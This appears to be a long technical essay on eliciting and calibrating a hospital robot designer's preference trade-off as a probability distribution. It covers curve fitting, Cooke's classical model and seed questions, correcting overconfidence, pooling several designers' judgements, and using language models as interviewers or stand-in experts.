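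Asking for quartiles may also guard against overconfidence. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) cites an experiment by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. The quartiles mark out a 50% range, so the designer's may well be a little too far apart, which would make any curve fitted to them too wide. That is probably safer than the usual error, a curve that is too narrow. However, none of these experiments asked people what they themselves would want.

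### Fitting a curve to three numbers

The designer's three answers, 2.5, 5 and 10, each double the one before. This suggests a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of x follows a bell curve. It also suits x because it rules out negative values. The curve is centred on the logarithm of 5, and since the upper quartile of a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations above its centre, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

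σ = ln(10/5) / 0.674 ≈ 1.03

and the average of x is

5 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 8.5

The average is higher than the median because the curve extends much further above 5 than below it. A robot that averages over this curve would just accept the 8-minute detour, which a robot that took the 5 literally would reject.

Answers are rarely this tidy, so interviewers use software. SHELF's package searches several standard families of curves for the best fit, and *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents a package that fits six families to quantiles or chips. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't match three judgements exactly. In O'Hagan's workshop on long-term illness, the experts rejected the first curve because it was symmetrical. They accepted a lognormal shifted to start at −2%, even though it ruled out any larger fall.

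The choice of curve matters because the quartiles don't determine how far x might exceed 10. At least two other standard curves fit the designer's answers. The log-logistic, under which the probability that x exceeds v is 1 / (1 + (v/5)^1.585), matches all three answers exactly. The exponential, under which that probability is 2^(−v/5), matches her median of 5 and upper quartile of 10 and misses her lower quartile by less than half a minute.

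| | Exponential | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Upper quartile | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value with a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Value with a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded | 33 | 55 | 91 |
| Average | 7.2 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Robot's choice when a detour adds 8 minutes | corridor | detour | detour |

The three curves hardly differ over the range the designer described, but the average under the log-logistic is 50% higher than under the exponential. If an engineer simply uses the curve that the software ranks as the best fit, that choice may determine the robot's route.

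### Asking about the tail

A fitted curve lets the interviewer ask about values the designer never mentioned. Under the lognormal, x has a one in ten chance of being above 19. The interviewer can ask the designer whether that sounds right, or whether she would be astonished in March to find herself accepting a 20-minute delay to avoid one close pass.

People seem to be better at judging a range they are shown than at producing one. Winman, Hansson and Juslin, in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer. According to Haran and colleagues, Winman and colleagues built a procedure on this finding, in which the interviewer shows a range, asks how likely it is to contain the true value, and widens or narrows it until that probability reaches the intended level. The lognormal's 80%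 range for x runs from about 1.3 to 19, so if the designer gives that range a probability of only 65%, the interviewer should widen it. The improvement did not last when people went back to producing their own ranges, so the interviewer would have to repeat the procedure for every quantity.

Suppose the designer says instead that x has only a one in twenty chance of being above 19. A lognormal with a median of 5 that fits this answer has an average of about 7 and quartiles of 2.9 and 8.6, which don't match the 2.5 and 10 she gave earlier. The interviewer should show her both curves and let her decide which answer to give up.

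She said she would be very surprised by a value below 1 or above 40, but the original lognormal gives these about 6% and 2% of the probability. Cutting the curve off at these limits would lower the average to 7.7. However, SHELF uses the limits mainly to stretch her thinking, so it is better to ask her first whether "very surprised" meant a chance of one in twelve or something much smaller.

The interviewer can now compare the fitted lognormal with the designer's earlier forecasts about particular detours. She gave herself an 85% chance of preferring a 3-minute detour, 40% for an 8-minute one and 10% for a 25-minute one. If she always chooses according to her x, the lognormal implies 69%, 32% and 6%. All three of her forecasts therefore imply a higher x than her quartiles do. Slovic's account of preference reversals would predict this if she thinks avoiding close passes matters more than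 speed. The interviewer should show her both sets of figures side by side before she settles on either.

Sometimes a curve with a single hump is the wrong shape. GSK's experts might think that a drug possibly had no effect but could not be harmful, and they tended to shift the whole curve towards higher values to keep it away from negative ones. GSK often found that a curve with two humps worked better. The designer might similarly see a 10% chance that passes at half a metre will bother nobody. If x is zero in that case and otherwise follows the lognormal, its average is 7.6.

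Nearly all of these adjustments affect whether the robot takes the 8-minute detour, because the average is close to 8, but none would change its decision about a 3-minute or 25-minute detour. If the hospital has only very short and very long detours, the interviewer can stop early. Otherwise, the interview can continue for as long as the designer is willing to answer questions. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that about 20 questions a day is reasonable, although they know of no study that has measured how answers deteriorate after that.

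A second interview on another day is also worthwhile. In IDEA, experts give a second private estimate after a discussion, and in several data sets they stayed close to their first answer unless they heard a good reason to change it. A designer working alone has no such discussion, so the second interview is most useful after she has seen new evidence, such as another month of incident reports.

### The written record

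SHELF's forms guide and document the session. One form records who was present, their conflicts of interest and their training. A second, filled in for each quantity, records the agreed definition, the evidence, the judgements and the interviewer's challenges to them.

O'Hagan describes a workshop of his in which the experts agreed on a 20% probability that the rate of long-term illness would rise by more than 4%, although only one of them had given it less than 25% beforehand. He questioned the figure and they had reasons for keeping it, but the record leaves out the exchange, so a reader may rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible. GSK usually has two interviewers in the room, one to lead the session and one to take notes and run the software.

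The designer's record should include her raw answers as well as the fitted curve. An engineer who later prefers the log-logistic can fit it to 2.5, 5 and 10, but cannot recover those numbers from an average of 8.5 alone. The record should also define a close pass, because x depends on that definition.

### Language models as interviewers

Two interviewers and a day of preparation are a lot of effort for a single number. A language model could do much of this work by asking the questions in order, fitting the curve and writing the record. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work in which a model helped to elicit knowledge from human experts interactively. Judging by the European Food Safety Authority's failed emails, a model would be most useful when a designer misunderstands a term such as "quartile". It could detect that her answers imply a U-shaped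 curve and explain the term again, which a questionnaire can't do.

A helpful model may suggest numbers during the interview. If the designer hesitates over her upper limit and the model offers "perhaps around 20?", it has given her the kind of anchor that SHELF's order of questions is meant to avoid. An agreeable model may also accept her first answer too readily, when the interviewer should challenge it. A fixed script would help with both problems. It is hard to judge whether a model does this worse than a person, partly because, as Hanea and colleagues observe, nobody has rigorously measured how much human interviewers affect the results either.

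### Language models as stand-in experts

A more radical idea is to question a language model instead of a person. Selby and colleagues told language models to act as experts, follow an elicitation protocol, and answer with a probability distribution. They compared the results with priors from six psychology researchers, who had estimated typical effect sizes in their own fields. They also asked the language models for December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities, then calculated how many real measurements a simple statistical model would need to predict the weather as well as they did. They conclude that the approach can improve predictions and reduce the data needed.

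Selby and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models tend to underestimate uncertainty, and other research in which repeatedly sampling a model failed to produce reasonable distributions of random numbers. An engineer therefore can't assume that the spread of a model's answers to a repeated question is a good measure of its uncertainty. These findings concern models from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable, so they may also be better calibrated. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, April 2026) sets out a plan to compare people and models directly. Each would give a distribution, and those whose distributions were narrower than the true one would count as overprecise.

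An overconfident prior from a model could outweigh the designer's own choices. Selby and colleagues measure confidence using the beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and it carries about as much weight as α + β observations. Suppose a model estimates how often the designer will prefer an 8-minute detour and returns a beta distribution with parameters 40 and 60. The average is 40%, and a learner will give it as much weight as 100 observed choices. If the designer then prefers the detour in nine of her next ten choices, the estimate rises only to 49/110, or 45%. With parameters 2 and 3, which also give an average of 40%, the same ten choices would raise the estimate to 11/15, or 73%.

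Better calibration would not make the model's guess match the designer's own uncertainty. If the model knows only that someone is designing a delivery robot for a hospital, it has to give the same distribution for a designer who is very sure of 5 and for one who would accept anything from 1 to 40. If designers disagree widely but each is sure of her own x, a well-calibrated model will give a wide distribution, while each designer would give a narrow one. If nearly all of them would settle on about 5 but few have thought about it yet, the model's distribution will be narrow when each designer's should be wide. A robot with the model's prior would then be slow to learn from the few designers who turn out to want something else.

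A model given the designer's emails and a record of her past choices could make a much better guess, perhaps even better than hers. But it would still be an outsider's estimate, based on evidence about her that the robot may also see later. If her reward file shifts the model's estimate towards 5, and the robot starts from that estimate and then learns from the same file, it counts the file's evidence for 5 twice.

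It seems more sensible to bring in the model's estimate after the designer has given her own. If her quartiles are 2.5 and 10 and the model's are 15 and 60, the interviewer can show her the model's reasons. These may include something she has overlooked, such as the greater danger of a fall for patients on blood thinners. She can then decide whether to move her quartiles.

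## Testing and correcting a designer's calibration

In the interview, the hospital designer gave a median of 5 minutes for x and quartiles of 2.5 and 10, and the fitted curve has an average of 8.5. She may have answered sincerely and still be much too confident. To find out, an interviewer has to ask her other questions of the same kind, which risk analysts call seed questions, and score her answers once the correct ones are known.

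### Hit rates and scoring rules

A hit rate is the share of a person's ranges that contain the true answer. For 50% ranges, the ideal hit rate is 50%. The designer could reach it without knowing anything by answering "between zero and a million minutes" half the time and "between 3 and 3.001 minutes" the other half.

Scoring rules are harder to cheat. A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, and statisticians call it proper if a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating what she really believes. For yes-or-no questions, the quadratic rule is

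score = 2r − r² − (1 − r)²

where r is the probability she gave to whatever actually happened. Suppose the designer believes there is a 40% chance that she will prefer an 8-minute detour. If she states 40%, she scores 0.28 if she picks the detour and 0.68 if she doesn't, so she expects 0.52 on average. If she exaggerates and states 10%, she scores −0.62 or 0.98 and expects only 0.34.

For ranges, the interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the answer falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the answer to the nearest end of the range. If the designer says "between 2 and 20" and the answer is 22, she scores 18 + 10 × 2 = 38. With "between 3 and 12", she would have scored 9 + 10 × 10 = 109.

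Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, objects that "rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality". If someone gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses and all 100 land heads, her total under the quadratic rule is the same as if 50 had, because the rule scores each toss separately. Rules that score whole distributions can also let a forecaster make up for misses by being narrow. In another of Cooke's examples, the truth is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One forecaster spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 and another from 0.3 to 0.7. The second rules out twice as much of the range, but both have the same expected score under a popular rule, the continuous ranked probability score.

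A spread that is narrow but inaccurate makes a bad prior for a robot, because the robot can never learn a value that its prior ruled out. An interviewer who wants to know whether a designer's spread is justified should therefore score its accuracy separately from its width.

### Cooke's two scores

Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in a 1991 book, tests calibration with seed questions. For each question, the designer gives the values that she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

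Suppose that out of ten true answers, 3, 2, 2 and 3 fall in the four bins. The test described by Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures how far these shares are from the expected ones by their relative entropy, and multiplies it by twice the number of questions:

2 × 10 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] ≈ 15.0

If she were calibrated and the questions were independent, this quantity would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom and would reach 15.0 only about twice in a thousand times. This p-value, 0.002, is her statistical accuracy. A cruder check also suggests that luck is a poor explanation. Six of the ten answers fell outside her 90% ranges, and a calibrated person would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts.

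Statistical accuracy can be as high as 1, but small differences mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two imaginary experts who give identical ranges for ten questions and differ only in four medians. One scores 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions, and the other scores 0.39, although both are well calibrated. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good.

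An overconfident person can also pass a test of ten questions. If the designer's answers had fallen 2, 3, 3 and 2, she would have scored 0.10 and passed, even though four of her ten 90% ranges had missed the true value. Cooke says that ten questions can identify only gross differences, but defends the number as a compromise that keeps the interview bearable. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a full-day workshop with up to 35 questions of interest, based on experience rather than experiments. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a study by Eggstaff and colleagues found no definitive minimum.

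The other score, information, measures how concentrated a person's distribution is compared with an even spread over the plausible range. If f₁ to f₄ are the probabilities she gives the four bins and r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the plausible range that the bins cover, her information on one question is

f₁ ln(f₁/r₁) + f₂ ln(f₂/r₂) + f₃ ln(f₃/r₃) + f₄ ln(f₄/r₄)

On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of 1.14, and someone who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55. This score doesn't depend on the true answer, so anyone can score highly by giving narrow ranges. Cooke multiplies it by the accuracy score, mostly to decide how much weight to give each panel member. Accuracy dominates the product because it varies by several orders of magnitude within a typical panel, while information usually varies by less than a factor of three.

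### How professional panels score

Cooke has collected results from panels that have used his method since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. In the 49 studies he had gathered by 2019, 530 experts answered seed questions from their own fields, and only 140 (26%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. Hanea and Nane's analysis of 322 experts from older studies found that 27% did. Most of the panels since 2006 had one or two experts above 0.05, and the statistical accuracy of a panel's best and worst members generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

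Part of the gap could be luck, but some experts really are better than their colleagues at judging their own uncertainty, at least across questions from one field. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average accuracy should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

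The 26% pass rate also depends on the test. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, scored the same 530 experts with four other measures. Between 17% and 62% passed, depending on the measure and on the curve drawn through each expert's answers. The most lenient measures gave less weight to true values that fell far outside an expert's range. Those cases matter most for the delivery robot, so the stricter figure is a better guide for the hospital, which should not assume that its designer would be among the quarter who pass.

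### Seed questions about wishes

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask people to predict something in their own field that will soon be known. Asking a designer to predict her own verdicts on robot runs she has not yet seen fits that description unusually well.

The interviewer could start with 15 trade-offs other than x, such as how many minutes of delay the designer would accept to avoid waking a patient, blocking a doorway or making a nurse with a full tray step aside. For each one, the designer gives her 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% points for the number of minutes she will turn out to accept. Some weeks later, she watches pairs of recordings. For example, the robot wakes a patient in one recording and arrives 8 minutes later in the other to avoid waking them. If she prefers the delay, a later pair has a longer one, and if not, a shorter one. Four choices narrow a range of 1 to 64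 minutes to a factor of about 1.3, so the 15 trade-offs take 60 choices. The interviewer should mix up the trade-offs so that the designer can't follow the search.

The designer should make all 15 predictions before seeing any results. If she learns that her first five ranges missed, she will probably widen the rest, and the score will no longer describe the answers she gave about x.

Cooke's test also treats the questions as independent, which they may not be. If the designer underestimates how much frightened patients will bother her, all her predictions about patients will be too low, and six misses could come from a single mistake. Including trade-offs that involve staff, equipment or noise at night makes this less likely, as does testing several designers with a few questions each.

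Measurement error will cause some of the misses. If the designer judges the same pair differently on different days, an estimate of her switching point from four choices may be wrong. If this error is as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the uncertainty she stated, her 50% ranges would contain the measured value only 37% of the time even if she were perfectly calibrated. The interviewer should measure a few trade-offs twice to see how much the results vary.

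If x is the only weight the hospital needs and it has the recordings, it should use the 60 choices to estimate x directly. Seed questions are more useful when the designer also has to weigh events that nobody can film safely, such as a robot knocking over a patient on blood thinners. Her record on milder events then gives some indication of how far to trust her range for the serious one.

### How well people predict their own choices

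Thunström, Nordström and Shogren (2015), in *Certainty and Overconfidence in Future Preferences for Food*, ran a similar experiment with snacks. They invited people in Stockholm to three lunchtime sessions a week apart, and 62 attended all three. At the first session, participants saw 13 familiar snacks, could taste them, predicted which two they would choose to take home at each of the next two sessions, and stated how certain they were. Their certainty averaged about 80%, but only 45% predicted both snacks correctly for the second session, and 44% for the third.

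They did far better than chance, since there are 78 possible pairs of snacks, but a gap of 35 percentage points is large for such an easy question. Those who felt most certain were the most overconfident, and the overconfident were willing to pay less for the right to change their minds later. An overconfident designer might likewise see little point in a robot that asks her questions before it acts.

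Many of the wrong predictions may not have mattered much. At the last session, the experimenters reminded 49 people of what they had chosen for themselves two weeks before. All 49 had earlier refused to pay for the right to change their minds. Only seven now offered money to change their choice, which suggests that most of the others liked the two options about equally. A designer who is wrong about an 8-minute detour when her x is really 7.5 makes the same harmless kind of error. Measuring the trade-off in minutes, rather than counting right and wrong choices, shows how far off she was.

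Snack choices also depend on mood and on what a person ate last week, so the designer may well predict her verdicts better than people predict their snacks. But experience alone might not help her much. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by the economists Chad Kendall and Anujit Chakraborty. People invested part of a dollar and could withdraw it later if the investment did badly. They almost always withdrew when they should have. Yet about 60% of them adjusted their initial investment in response to the size of a loss they would never have accepted, and they learned very little over 20 or more rounds.

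In the model that best fitted the investors' behaviour, people expect to make occasional mistakes in the future but almost never do. The designer might likewise attribute her 10% forecast for the 25-minute detour entirely to slips. If she is like the investors, she overestimates how often she will slip, so some of the 10% should count as real uncertainty about x.

Her values may also change. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) found that people underestimated how much their personality, values and performance would change. She may therefore look better calibrated if she gives her verdicts three weeks after the interview than if she gives them after a year of living with the robot.

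### Whether calibration on facts carries over

Factual seed questions take much less time and effort. The designer could estimate how many close passes the robot made per hundred deliveries last month, or how many complaints the wards sent in, and the interviewer could score her answers the same afternoon.

Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because skill at one task may not transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly those quantities were related. The designer's predictions of complaints and of her own verdicts have the same format, but they draw on different knowledge. The shuffling test by Cooke and colleagues shows that calibration persists across factual questions in one field, but it does not show that calibration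 extends to wishes.

Factual questions test the designer's uncertainty about how often people stumble, but not about how much a frightened patient matters. If she does very badly on facts about her own hospital, the interviewer has good reason to doubt her range for x too. Doing well would be much weaker evidence that her range is reliable, because she might be careful about numbers she can look up but not about her own preferences.

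### Widening the curve

Suppose only 30% of the designer's 50% ranges contain the answer. If her medians are about right and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an analyst can work out how much wider her ranges should be. The middle 50% of a bell curve extends 0.674 standard deviations either side of its centre, and the middle 30% extends only 0.385. Her stated ranges have reached only as far as a true 30% range would, so the analyst multiplies her spread by

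0.674 / 0.385 ≈ 1.75

The standard deviation of the logarithm of x was 1.03 and becomes 1.80. The median stays at 5, the quartiles move from 2.5 and 10 to about 1.5 and 17, and the average becomes

5 × e^(1.80²/2) ≈ 25

A robot that plans on the average would therefore accept detours of up to 25 minutes instead of 8.5.

Yes-or-no forecasts need a different correction. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) discusses a widely used one, which works on odds:

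corrected odds = δ × (stated odds)^γ

The analyst estimates δ and γ from the person's record. If δ is 1 and γ is less than 1, every forecast moves towards 50%. With γ at 0.5, the designer's forecasts of 85%, 40% and 10% for the 3-minute, 8-minute and 25-minute detours become 70%, 45% and 25%. The change again affects high values of x most, since the chance that she would accept 25 minutes has risen from 10% to 25%.

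### How much a few seeds can support

The jump from 8.5 to 25 is dangerous if it is based on ten questions. A perfectly calibrated designer would get three or fewer hits out of ten about 17% of the time by chance, and one hit more or less changes the result enormously.

| Hits out of ten 50% ranges | Spread multiplied by | Average x |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 12 |
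| 3 | 1.75 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.66 | 211 |

A calibrated designer would have a hit rate of 30% or lower about 6% of the time with 20 questions, and less than 1% of the time with 40. But few designers will sit through 40 trade-offs with four choices each.

Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, treat the widening factors as uncertain and estimate them from the record. They also let the median move and the two sides of the range widen by different amounts. They used data from a space debris study in which seven experts each answered 26 seed questions. For one expert, 18 of the 26 true values fell outside his 90% ranges, when two or three should have. His next forecast had a median of 712 and a 90% range of 572 to 865. After correction, the median was 335 and the range was 2 to 1,490.

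Their preferred version also uses the other experts' answers, assuming that people in one field tend to err in similar ways. This moderates a correction based on only a few answers. As a rough example, suppose the analyst estimates a hit rate of 45% from other designers' records and gives that as much weight as 20 questions. The designer's three hits in ten then bring the estimate to (9 + 3)/(20 + 10) = 40%, and her average x rises to 12 instead of 25. No such records exist yet for reward designers, so the analyst would have to guess the 45%.

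The same correction factor may not suit every question. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, allow an expert's bias to vary with the size of the true value. A designer could be well calibrated about trade-offs worth 2 or 3 minutes and badly overconfident about those worth 30. If most of the seed questions concern mild annoyances, the correction is least reliable for serious harms, which are the cases that matter most to the hospital.

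The shape of the curve is doubtful too. About three quarters of the corrected average of 25 comes from values of x above 40 minutes, which the designer said would surprise her very much. If the analyst cuts off the widened curve at the designer's limits of 1 and 40, the average drops to 9.4. But her limits may be as overconfident as her quartiles, and real errors can be larger than a bell curve suggests. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined about 10,000 expert forecasts and found that the average percentage error never stabilized as he added more forecasts, because ever larger errors kept appearing.

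Using the widened curve automatically therefore seems unwise. The hit rate gives some evidence about the middle of the designer's distribution but almost none about values above 40, so the interviewer should show her the corrected quartiles and ask about the rest of the distribution. The widened curve gives x a one in eight chance of exceeding 40. If she can imagine making a patient wait 40 minutes for painkillers so that the robot avoids one close pass, the long tail can stay. If she finds that wait absurd even after looking at her record, she has a reason to shorten the tail that could not have come from the seed questions.

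Telling the designer about the correction also addresses an objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. He warned that an expert who suspects an analyst of adjusting her answers may adjust them first, which puts both of them on an "escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong reply, though they believe most experts would want the correction. If the designer sees her score and gives wider ranges herself, the analyst should not widen them again by a factor of 1.75, because that factor was based on her earlier answers. The analyst would need a new set of seed questions to check whether the new ranges are wide enough.

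## Combining the judgements of several designers

A hospital would normally ask more than one person what its robot should do. Suppose it asks the chief pharmacist, who hears about every late painkiller, and the head nurse, who helps patients up when they fall. The pharmacist gives a median of 5 minutes for x, and the nurse gives 80. Both are fairly sure, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithm of x, so the pharmacist's 80% range runs from about 2.6 to 9.5 minutes and the nurse's from about 42 to 152.

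Two designers are enough to show how differently the methods of combining judgements behave, but a real exercise would need more. Hanea and colleagues report that the main protocols advise using four to ten experts, because one odd answer can distort a smaller group and extra members add little beyond about twelve.

### Averaging the distributions

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, give the two standard formulas. If f₁ and f₂ are the designers' distributions and w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to 1, the linear pool is the weighted average

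f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)

and the logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean

f(x) = k × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂

where k makes the total probability 1. People also often average the answers themselves, taking the mean of the two medians, the mean of the two lower quartiles and so on. With equal weights, the three rules give very different results.

| | Pharmacist | Nurse | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Averaged answers |
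|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median x | 5 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 42.5 |
| Average x | 5.7 | 91 | 48 | 23 | 48 |
| Probability that x is between 10 and 40 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 83% | 45% |

The linear pool has two peaks, one for each designer, and almost nothing between them. Its median of 20 just marks the point that separates the peaks. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 20, the geometric mean of 5 and 80, and is exactly as narrow as each designer's own curve. But the pharmacist gives only a 0.3% chance that x is above 20, and the nurse gives the same chance that it is below. A robot with this prior would be confident that x is near 20, which both designers think is almost certainly wrong.

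A logarithmic pool also lets any one person veto a value. If the nurse gave zero probability to everything below 30, the pool would too, however strongly the pharmacist favoured 5. If their two ranges didn't overlap at all, the pool would be undefined.

The logarithmic pool does have one advantage for a learning system. If both designers would interpret new evidence in the same way, an analyst gets the same result by pooling their distributions before or after updating them. With a linear pool, the order matters. Suppose a piece of evidence that is right 90% of the time indicates that x is above 20. If the analyst has already pooled the distributions, the nurse's share of the pool rises from 50% to 90%, because her distribution gave the evidence a much higher probability. If the analyst updates each distribution separately and then pools them, both designers keep their 50%. So when there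 is a single true x, the analyst should form the linear pool first and then update it, so that the evidence changes the designers' shares.

Averaging the answers is easy but tends to give an overconfident result. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of 33 expert panels. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, asked eight groups, 58 people in all, to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. For a typical group, the 90% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time when the researchers averaged the answers and 85% when they used a linear pool.

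A linear pool of two perfectly calibrated people's judgements may not be calibrated. Tang and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, relabelled here for the hospital. Suppose close passes lead to complaints 10% of the time for staff, 50% for walking patients and 70% for patients in wheelchairs, and the three groups are passed equally often. The pharmacist distinguishes only wheelchairs from everyone else, so he says 70% for wheelchairs and 30% for the rest. The nurse distinguishes only staff from patients, so she says 10% for staff and 60% for patients. Both are calibrated, but their averages are wrong for all three groups: 20% for staff, 45% for walking patients and 65% for wheelchairs. Together they know enough to work out the correct figures, but averaging their estimates doesn't combine what they know.

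### Discussion before a joint answer

In SHELF, experts combine their knowledge through discussion. Each expert first goes through the private interview, as a single designer would, and the group then sees all the fitted curves and discusses why they differ. The facilitator then asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and the group agrees on one distribution and checks what it implies.

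The imaginary observer makes it easier to agree, because nobody has to give up a personal opinion. The pharmacist can still think that x is about 5 while accepting that an outsider who had heard the nurse would allow for much higher values. But someone senior or stubborn can still dominate the conversation. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025), a review of 41 publications about clinical trials, lists this among the risks. Twelve of the publications used a group consensus and 17 used a mathematical pool. When a group can't agree, it sometimes splits into optimists and pessimists, with a separate distribution for each subgroup.

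The IDEA protocol also starts with private answers. The experts then see and discuss one another's answers, and each gives a second private answer. An analyst averages the second set. The process can run by email, and the experts don't have to reach a consensus. Delphi is similar, but the experts often never meet and don't know who gave which answer.

IDEA is probably the better choice for designers who may disagree about what they want. Its two sets of private answers show who changed their answers, by how much, and in response to which argument. SHELF's single agreed curve alone doesn't show whether the designers agreed because of a good argument or because the pharmacist got tired.

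### Weights earned on seed questions

Cooke's classical model combines the experts' answers in a linear pool, without the experts discussing them. Each expert's weight is the product of their accuracy and information scores on the seed questions. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that makes the pool score best on the seed questions.

Suppose the pharmacist scores 0.40 for accuracy and 1.1 for information, and the nurse scores 0.02 and 1.5. The products are 0.44 and 0.03, so he gets 94% of the weight and she gets 6%. The pool's average x is then 11. If the cutoff excludes her, the average falls to 5.7, and the robot no longer takes an 8-minute detour to avoid a close pass.

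Such lopsided weights are common. In 12 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, the weighted pool scored exactly the same as the best single expert, presumably because that person had all the weight.

Williams and colleagues compared Cooke's method with SHELF and with equal weights, using three specialists in motor neurone disease who were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test. The specialists answered ten seed questions alone and then again as a group under SHELF. On a scoring rule where lower is better, SHELF scored 34.9, Cooke's weights 36.3 and equal weights 37.3, while the individuals scored between 40.2 and 48.5. Cooke's weights gave the most accurate medians.

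The comparison is slightly biased towards SHELF, because the group was answering the questions for the second time and had a facilitator to explain them. SHELF's distributions were also narrower than the others, which might reflect shared knowledge or shared overconfidence. With three people and ten questions, the study is too small to show which method is better in general, but it does support combining several people's judgements in some way.

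It also shows how performance weights can go wrong. Four of the ten questions asked for a number of patients per 100,000 instead of a percentage, and one specialist's answers to these differed greatly from his colleagues'. He may have had trouble with the scale, since his views moved closer to theirs when the group talked. Cooke's method gave him a weight of zero, but without those four questions he would have had 45%, the largest weight of the three. A designer who misreads "minutes per close pass" could lose her influence over the robot in the same way.

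### The dispute over performance weights

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the seed questions used to calculate them, as expected. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether they still do better on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used the new weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

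In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that this test is biased against his method. Removing a question raises the weights of the experts who got it wrong relative to those who got it right, so the weights always favour a bad prediction of the removed question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have equal weight and the pool gives heads a probability of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second, so the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. If the analyst removes a head instead, the pool gives the missing head the same 32%.

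In his own test, Cooke split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to set the weights for predicting the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a result at least this strong would happen about 0.5% of the time. Cooke gives 0.12%, but that is the chance of more than 20 wins. The two comparisons from each panel are not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 0.5% suggests.

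The later study by Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 panels. The combined score is accuracy multiplied by information, and the advantage came entirely from information. The performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their accuracy score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss of accuracy small, given how widely accuracy scores vary within a panel, and someone who needs a precise estimate of pollution might well accept it. A reward learner gains less from a narrow prior, because it can narrow the distribution itself as evidence comes in, and it recovers slowly if that prior is wrong.

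Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, insist that only experiments can determine whether unequal weights are useful. According to Williams and colleagues, they also consider ten seed questions too few to tell whether someone is calibrated, and estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two people's calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In the same exchange, Cooke objects in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that Bolger and Rowe ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. Both sides make a fair point. The data show that performance weights often do better on Cooke's own measure, but they come from commissioned studies in which nobody randomly assigned panels to methods.

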